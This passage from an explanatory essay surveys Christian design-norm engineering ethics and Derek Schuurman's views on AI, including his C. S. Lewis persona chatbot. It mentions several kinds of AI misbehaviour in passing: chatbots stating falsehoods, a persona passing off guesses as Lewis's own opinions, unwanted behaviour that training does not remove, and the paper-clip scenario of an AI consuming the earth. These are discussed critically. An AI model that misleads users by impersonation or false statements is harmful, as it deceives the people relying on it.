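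The computer scientist Nick Breems, who also draws on Dooyeweerd, goes beyond the matrix by suggesting that developers might encode norms in software, so that a program could behave well after its developer's work is over. Schuurman reports in *Virtue and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that Breems acknowledges it would be hard to translate nuanced norms that people grasp intuitively into goals for a program.

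Twenty-two years after Ermer and VanderLeest's matrix, Foster and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully explored a systematic way to apply the norms. The matrix systematises only the adding up of scores and doesn't explain why a monitor should get a two for justice rather than a five. Foster and colleagues address the earlier step of choosing the scores. They adapted the Quaker practice of "queries", open questions for self-examination, into a series of questions to help designers apply the norms. They then surveyed engineers on how the queries might help them evaluate something they had recently designed.

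The norms have become popular among Christian engineering teachers. In *Twenty-Five Years of Christian Engineering*, VanderLeest (2017) surveyed 111 conference papers and found that authors commonly applied the norms to technology but mostly applied virtues to engineers' own behaviour. He also noted that he and another author had identified tensions among the norms.

There is much less evidence that the teaching works. Ermer and VanderLeest predicted that students would be more likely to adopt an ethical standard, but their abstract reports no test of this. The survey by Foster and colleagues concerned the usefulness of the queries, and no study appears to have measured whether students who learn the norms go on to design better products. Mei's interviews offer only mixed anecdotes. Samuel Stonehouse, a recent graduate, said the norms could seem like a "checklist" at the end of a project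 and that nobody had taught students what to do when norms conflict. Mark Michmerhuizen, an engineering professor, replied that a full toolbox doesn't make someone a carpenter.

### Where the duties come from

The economic aspect implies a duty of stewardship only because Dooyeweerd identifies its kernel as frugality, which people already praise. A wasteful monitor functions in the economic aspect just as a frugal one does, since both use up resources. An economist who defined the aspect as exchange could accept that it exists without deriving that duty from it.

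Dooyeweerd's followers would reply that this objection assumes a world of bare facts to which people later add values. For Dooyeweerd, meaning is more fundamental than existence, and nothing exists apart from the laws and norms that govern it. This reply is consistent, but it will persuade only those who already accept that such norms exist independently of people, which is the point in dispute.

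The norm of stewardship includes more than the kernel of frugality. Calvin's sheet describes it as a respectful and caring use of "creational resources", with concern for the environment. A factory can be frugal with its own materials and still poison a river. This added duty to care for the environment resembles the instruction in Genesis to "keep" the garden.

Transparency has a similar gap, because a false reading on the monitor represents something in symbols just as a true one does. Here Schuurman appeals to the commandment against bearing false witness, and he supports justice with a verse from Micah. He adds that love of God and neighbour summarises all the norms. Much of what the norms require seems to come from the Bible and ordinary moral experience, with the aspects serving as a reminder of which areas the designer should consider.

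Ermer's wording also supports this. In 2002 she presented the same decision-matrix method to two audiences. In *A Normative Approach to Ethical Engineering Design*, written for a Christian conference, she called design norms "moral guidelines based on Biblical principles". In the abstract she and VanderLeest wrote for the American Society for Engineering Education, design norms are simply "moral guidelines".

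A secular list would include most of the same concerns. ABET, which accredits engineering programmes, requires graduates to consider public health, safety and welfare, along with cultural, social, environmental and economic factors. Those requirements overlap with caring, trust, cultural appropriateness, the social norm and stewardship. Secular designers also care about fairness, honesty and products that are pleasant to use. Only the religious half of the trust norm has no secular equivalent, though secular designers could still worry about the habits a device encourages.

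Dooyeweerd's philosophy might still add the claim that these norms hold for everyone. Designers who start from people's values have to deal with differences in those values, and *From Value- to Norm-sensitive Design* discusses the cross-cultural problems of value-sensitive design, an approach to building human values into technology. A Dooyeweerdian can say that justice binds people in every culture, whatever they value. But people still have to work out what justice requires of a monitor, and the changing lists suggest that they formulate norms differently even within one small tradition.

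### The yield for engineers

Some within the movement have also doubted what the philosophy adds. At a 1994 symposium, Henk Geertsema judged that Dooyeweerd had supplied "an excellent framework" for assessing the results of science, but that the philosophy had "hardly led to a different way of doing science" and had contributed little to the dialogue with outsiders. Maarten Verkerk quotes this verdict in *A philosophy-based ‘toolbox’ for designing technology* (2014) and tries to answer it for engineering.

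Verkerk's starting point was a complaint from Paulo Ribeiro, an electrical engineer then at Calvin. Ribeiro fully shared the commitments behind *Responsible Technology* but found that the book did not connect Christian philosophy to engineering practice. He was working on future electricity grids and felt that his simplified models led to wrong designs. Verkerk and engineers from several fields held workshops to discuss expensive design failures and try out philosophical ideas on them. They dropped the word "modal" because it raised too many questions, and spoke instead of a "theory of many aspects".

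The result was the Triple I model, which directs engineers to the *identity* of the practice in which people will use a product, the *inclusion* of everyone with a justified interest in it, and the *ideals* that shape the design. The identity of a practice depends on its leading aspect. In Verkerk's example, the economic aspect leads in a shop's internet portal because the portal exists to support purchases. A portal that helps patients manage a chronic disease may use similar software, but the moral aspect of care should lead.

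This idea doesn't supply exact weights for the norms, but it gives a reason to prefer some weights to others, which a plain list of norms does not. If care leads in a hospital, the team that gave price three times the weight of caring has misunderstood what a monitor is for. Basden still leaves some room for dispute, since he describes hospital monitoring equipment as led by the ethical aspect, the biotic aspect or both.

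Verkerk is more optimistic about conflicts of interest. He thinks a good design can in principle satisfy all the justified interests, because they complement rather than contradict each other. His example is orthopaedic shoes, where designers want freedom to choose materials and insurers want a good price. Those interests can easily conflict, and if only compatible interests count as "justified", his claim is true by definition.

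As evidence of progress, Verkerk cites an article in an engineering journal, a working group on the ethics of electricity grids that adopted the model as a philosophical starting point, and a compliment from the leader of a European Union committee. These examples show that some engineers and officials found the ideas helpful, which partly answers Geertsema's remark about outsiders. They don't show that anyone designed a better grid, and Verkerk himself writes that the model's impact "cannot be estimated yet". He also finds it disappointing, from a practitioner's point of view, that Dooyeweerd's interpreters still disagree about basic concepts. They dispute, for example, the nature of the historical aspect, from which engineers derive the norm of cultural appropriateness.

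## What the framework says about artificial intelligence

Schuurman's latest long work on AI is "The Challenges and Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence", an article in *Christian Higher Education* (2026). In Theopolis Institute's *AI and the Danger of Ontological Confusion*, a reply to an essay by Jonathan Barlow, he says the article explores design norms for AI, and he calls finding them a crucial area for research. In Calvin University's *Keeping Learning Human* (2026), he says that many researchers focus on what AI can do, but that people need to discern what they ought to do with it. In August 2026 he discussed human nature, responsible design and autonomous weapons with the podcast host Camden Bucey in Reformed Forum's *Beyond Babel*.

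Schuurman asks what people and machines are before he asks what machines ought to do. Philosophers call the first question ontological because it concerns what something is.

### What people and machines are

Schuurman developed the ontology-first rule over several years. In a conference paper, VanderLeest and Schuurman (2015) argued that nobody can tell whether a human-like machine is possible without first understanding what it means to be human. They listed attributes that might define a person and then turned to the Bible. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Schuurman wrote that people are "often captivated by what things can do", and that they should settle what humans and machines are before deciding how to use AI. He credits this order to the theologian Craig Bartholomew, who starts from the belief that God made the world and made human beings in his image.

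Schuurman thinks people who skip this step will treat machines as if they were human, and will then think too highly of machines and lose sight of what is distinctive about people.

He also thinks they will be open to reductionism. One form is physicalism, the view that the brain and the laws of physics and chemistry fully explain the mind. Another is the view that everything is computation. Schuurman cites the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, who wrote that all processes "can be viewed as computation". In Christianity Today, Schuurman discusses "dataism", which the historian Yuval Noah Harari describes as the view that organisms are algorithms. To show where this leads, Schuurman gives the example of the "griefbot", a chatbot that imitates a dead person using their emails and voice recordings. He objects that data is "only an echo of one aspect of a person's life". He also sees a return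 of Gnosticism in the hope of living on as software, whereas Christians expect God to raise the body.

The charge of reductionism fits some of these claims better than others. Someone can view a conversation as computation, just as they can view it as sound waves, without believing that it is nothing else. Dooyeweerd's followers could accept that view. To counter the stronger claim that people are *only* computation, Schuurman relies on Matthew Dickerson's *The Mind and the Machine*, which traces troubling implications of physicalism for free will, creativity and reason. A physicalist could answer that an unwelcome conclusion may still be true. Schuurman is open about starting from a different worldview, so his argument gives Christians reasons to reject physicalism but gives physicalists little reason to change their minds.

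### Whether the rule depends on what machines cannot do

Schuurman knows from experience that claims about the limits of AI go out of date. He recalls in Christian Scholar's Review that as a graduate student he would have scoffed at the idea of a self-driving car, and that Google demonstrated one within the decade. If he distinguished people from machines by what only people can do, he would have had to keep revising the distinction.

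Schuurman bases human uniqueness on the image of God. He quotes the Dutch theologian Herman Bavinck, who wrote that a human being does not "bear or have" the image of God but *is* that image. On this view the image is not an ability such as reasoning or speech, so a machine cannot acquire it by reasoning or speaking well. Schuurman concludes that the image endures even as machines do more of the things that only humans could once do. In his reply to Barlow, he agrees that it is an "erroneous concession" to look for human uniqueness in the quality of human output. He also cites the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that asking whether machines can think is about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim.

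This answer is sound if one accepts its premises, and it avoids ranking people by performance, which would also count against infants and people with severe disabilities. But a fact about human beings does not establish what machines lack. Christian teaching does not regard animals as the image of God either, yet they can suffer. Schuurman needs a separate argument to show that a machine has no awareness or that people owe it nothing.

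Scott Hawley, a physicist at Belmont University, examined the rule in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). His paper appeared with Schuurman's article in a theme issue of *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith* that Schuurman co-edited. Schuurman had posted a draft of his article with the call for papers in January 2018. Hawley identified three obstacles to saying what AI is. Researchers keep changing the definition. People stop calling a technology AI once they are used to it, as many have with speech recognition. They also tend to see human qualities in machines, even when they know better.

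Hawley's evidence for this last tendency includes his own experience. He had written equation-solving programs for years without thinking of them as learners, but when he ran a small neural network that gradually learned to add binary numbers, he found himself cheering it on. Rebuilding its calculations in a spreadsheet dampened his enthusiasm only somewhat, and two years later he felt much the same excitement when he showed the program to students.

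Hawley doubted that a rigorous ontology of AI was necessary. He asked what it would add to the alternative of studying what AI does within a larger system of people and machines. He also noted that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson treats humans and machines as unequal to preserve the social order, without appealing to the image of God, and that many of her practical conclusions match Christian ones. He warned philosophers and theologians that someone who says "AI doesn't do X" may soon hear that it has been doing X for the past six months.

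The shifting definitions of AI only slightly weaken Schuurman's rule, because it requires just the claim that machines are not persons, whatever people call AI. Hawley's story about the neural network supports him, since it suggests that technical knowledge does not stop people from confusing machines with persons. Bryson's position is a greater challenge, because if she can reach similar rules from a different starting point, the image of God may explain why Christians accept those rules but not be needed to justify them.

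### Why AI cannot be virtuous

In *Virtue and Artificial Intelligence*, Schuurman argues that virtue requires a moral agent. Drawing on Aristotle, he says that to be morally responsible, agents must control whether they act and be aware of what they are doing.

He argues that AI fails the first condition because training fixes the weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network turns an input into an output. After that, the same input always leads to the same output. Programs that seem to choose at random usually use pseudorandom numbers, which also come from a fixed procedure. AI fails the second condition, he says, because it only performs calculations and has no more awareness than a spreadsheet. He also quotes the description of a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together without reference to meaning.

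The argument about control is the weaker of the two. If an engineer connected the program to a truly random source, such as radioactive decay, its outputs would no longer be predetermined, but nobody would think this made it responsible. Many philosophers also hold that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determined their actions. The argument about awareness assumes that calculation cannot produce awareness, which physicalists dispute. Hawley's warning applies to the comparison with a parrot, because the comparison depends partly on how language models work and what they can do.

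Schuurman takes another reason from Dooyeweerd, who held that everything functions in all the aspects, but only humans function as *subjects*, or active participants, in normative aspects such as justice, ethics and faith. A hospital monitor can be the object of a just or unjust decision but cannot act justly. This reason does not depend on random numbers or on the state of the technology, though it will persuade only people who accept Dooyeweerd's philosophy.

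Schuurman allows for "virtue-by-proxy", in which virtuous designers build machines that behave as a virtuous person would. For example, a humble programmer expects mistakes and adds extensive error detection, and a self-driving car can imitate a courteous driver. Developers can also train a model on people's ratings of its answers, in which case Schuurman notes that the virtues come from the raters rather than the programmers. He thinks the idea has limited practical use because raters disagree and usually just rank one output above another, and because it is hard to imagine a program that approximates courage or magnanimity.

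Schuurman has somewhat more hope that AI can help people become virtuous. Following Aristotle, he believes that habits form character, and software already prompts people to exercise, pray or spend less time on their phones. He cites an experiment by Boyoung Kim and colleagues in which a robot gave people spoken advice about honesty. The results suggested that robots may not be suitable moral advisers, so he expects more from repeated nudges than from lectures. Nudges can also encourage vices, such as sloth when a streaming service starts the next episode automatically.

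Schuurman adds that for Christians, virtue is more than good behaviour. Humility includes trusting in God's care, and Christian character is partly the work of the Holy Spirit, so an app can contribute only modestly to it. He would rather build machines for "virtue amplification" than for artificial virtue. He adapts this idea from the computer scientist Fred Brooks, who preferred machines that amplify human intelligence to machines that replace it.

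### The C. S. Lewis chatbot

Schuurman built a chatbot that spoke as Abraham Kuyper to see whether such a tool could help people learn about great Christian thinkers. According to WORLD's *Cyber-Tolkiens?*, he was not entirely comfortable with the chatbot calling itself "I", but he went on to build others, including one that spoke as C. S. Lewis.

Schuurman discussed the Lewis chatbot in a talk at Gordon College in Massachusetts on 21 November 2024. He explained on a podcast, Pints with Jack's *The Lewisinator*, that he wrote prompts telling ChatGPT to take on Lewis's personality and connected it to a web page. He did not train a model on Lewis's writings, although Gordon College's *Can AI Chatbots Reflect the Image of God?* (2024) describes them as the chatbot's "training model". He would have liked the program to look up passages in Lewis's books, but that required permission from the copyright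 holders.

Schuurman criticized chatbot personas that same month in *The Problem with Chatbot Personas*, published in Christian Scholar's Review. He had addressed the chatbot as "Jack", Lewis's nickname, and asked what it thought of the journal. The chatbot called Jack a name "I hold dear" and praised the journal's mission. Schuurman concluded that machines that mimic people risk causing "ontological confusion". He then asked ChatGPT the same question without a persona, and it answered that Lewis "would likely have appreciated" the journal. Schuurman preferred this answer because it gave relevant information without using "I".

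Schuurman's verdict concerns the persona. The table extends it to the rest of the framework and shows which judgements are his own and which apply his ideas.

| Step | Judgement on the Lewis chatbot | Whose judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ontology | It is a machine and should not present itself as a person | Schuurman's |
| Structure | It draws on patterns in language, which belong to a good creation | Schuurman's about ChatGPT, applied to this chatbot |
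| Direction | It serves the good aim of learning about Lewis, but by impersonating him | Application |
| Transparency | Users cannot tell Lewis's opinions from invented ones | Application |
| Justice | It attributes opinions to a dead man who cannot correct them | Application |
| Social norm | It may replace discussion with people who know Lewis's work | Application |
| Trust | It may borrow Lewis's authority for whatever it says | Application |

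Under the norms, the change of pronoun matters less than the words "would likely have", which mark the answer as a guess. When the chatbot spoke as Lewis, it presented its guess as his own opinion. Removing the persona therefore helps with transparency, justice and trust, but it does not make the guess more accurate.

Schuurman also argues in the 2023 article that designers in effect deceive people when they give a machine a human appearance and human replies. This argument is less convincing for a program that imitates Lewis, since anyone who knows that Lewis is dead knows that he isn't writing the replies. Lewis wrote *The Screwtape Letters* in the voice of a devil, and readers were not deceived. The worry about habit is more persuasive. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was startled by how emotionally some people responded to it, and Hawley grew fond of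 a program even though he could inspect its every calculation.

Adam Smith, a political philosopher at the University of Dubuque, thought Schuurman had not gone far enough. In *The Real Problem with Chatbot Personas*, published in Christian Scholar's Review, he wrote that people who treat machines as human risk becoming more like machines themselves. He also objected to the version without a persona, because a student who grew up getting "relevant information" from a chatbot might never have bothered to read Lewis's books and so come to know how Lewis thought. Smith offers an anecdote about one impatient student but no evidence that chatbot users read less. Schuurman grants part of the point in his reply to Barlow, where he adopts Marshall McLuhan's idea that a tool extends one human capacity while the user's own capacity weakens. If McLuhan is right, even a chatbot without a persona could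 leave people less able to think for themselves.

### Pastors and carers

Schuurman thinks that once people blur the line between persons and machines, replacing people in roles that depend on human care is a small step. His examples are child care, elder care, teaching and pastoring, and he writes that machines cannot take over the care and wisdom these roles require "regardless of how well they perform". In 2019 he had listed robots for child and elder care as an open question, but by 2023 he was citing the social scientist Sherry Turkle, who argues that children learn empathy from being with other people and cannot learn it from a robot.

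Schuurman's fullest argument is about pastors. On the Beeson Podcast in 2025, he said that a pastor lives among particular people and prepares a message for them with the help of the Holy Spirit, and that Christ came in a body rather than as a text. He accepts that pastors may use AI for research, much as they would a Bible commentary. In *Seeking Shalom through AI*, a news article from his denomination, the CRCNA, he warns in particular about an AI pastor or counsellor that pretends to be a person.

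Schuurman also told the podcast that language models are "unreliable narrators" because they sometimes produce false statements. More accurate models would weaken that objection but would not affect his argument about living among a congregation. That argument is strongest where a machine would replace a person who is willing and able to help. It is less clear what he would say about a lonely old man whom nobody visits. Schuurman could answer that the man's neighbours or church ought to visit him, and that a robot might give them an excuse not to. But this would not show that the man is better off without the robot until they do.

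### Alignment, weapons and regulation

In his 2023 essay on ChatGPT, Schuurman described alignment as the challenge of matching an AI system to its designers' goals and values. In the article on virtue, published later that year, he described it as steering AI towards human goals and ethical behaviour. The difference matters in his framework because a system could do exactly what its designers want and still have a bad direction, if they want something bad.

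Schuurman has mostly warned against extremes on existential risk. The 2019 article quotes Stephen Hawking's fear that AI could end the human race, but Schuurman remarked that such threats may seem far-fetched and treated job losses as more immediate. In 2023 he used Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an AI told to make paper clips converts the earth into them, as a cautionary tale. His 2026 statement for Calvin sets warnings of extinction beside predictions of utopia. He does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is in any of these works. His belief that no part of creation is the villain does not provide an estimate either, since a thing can be dangerous without being evil.

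Schuurman's position on autonomous weapons has become somewhat clearer. In 2019 he only asked whether armies should be allowed to use lethal autonomous robots. Reformed Forum's summary of the 2026 interview lists such weapons alongside the need to keep "human moral judgment and accountability in the loop". His account of moral agency supports that requirement because it implies that a machine cannot be responsible for a killing. The account does not settle whether a person must approve each strike or whether a commander setting the rules in advance is enough.

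At Gordon College, Schuurman called for regulation to protect people and their information. The Relevant article goes further and praises the European Union's approach. It describes a ban on uses with unacceptable risks (such as mass surveillance), compulsory assessments for high-risk uses (such as autonomous vehicles), and lighter transparency rules for limited risks. The article has no byline or publication date online. Its author has colleagues at Calvin and uses several of Schuurman's favourite quotations, so Schuurman probably wrote it, but his support for the EU's rules is less certain than his support for regulation in general.

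### Harm that nobody intended

Schuurman writes in Christianity Today that problems with AI come from misdirecting the possibilities of creation, not from defects in those possibilities. This account explains propaganda well, because someone chooses to spread it. It is harder to apply to a system that causes harm its designers neither wanted nor expected. The designers may have meant well, and the machine cannot have disobeyed God, since Schuurman does not consider it a moral agent.

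Schuurman addresses part of the problem by quoting a statement on computing and responsibility by a group of philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists. It holds people who design, develop or deploy a system responsible for its "foreseeable effects". For example, nobody intends a chatbot to make a particular false statement, but Schuurman says the possibility is built into how language models work. A company that sells such a model as a source of medical advice can therefore foresee that it will sometimes mislead patients, even if it cannot predict which ones. In the framework's terms, the misdirection lies in the decision to use the model for that purpose.

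The same reasoning could cover more serious behaviour. Schuurman acknowledges that developers struggle to train unwanted behaviour out of language models. If they know this and release a powerful system anyway, they are answerable for that choice, although they did not choose what the system went on to do. An undependable system also violates the norm of trust, even if its makers were careful and sincere.

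Some effects of AI systems may be impossible to foresee. Schuurman could attribute these to the fall, but that would not identify anyone who should have acted differently or what an engineer should change. The norms would still show that the result was bad, but engineers would have to study the system to find out why it behaved as it did and how to prevent the same result.
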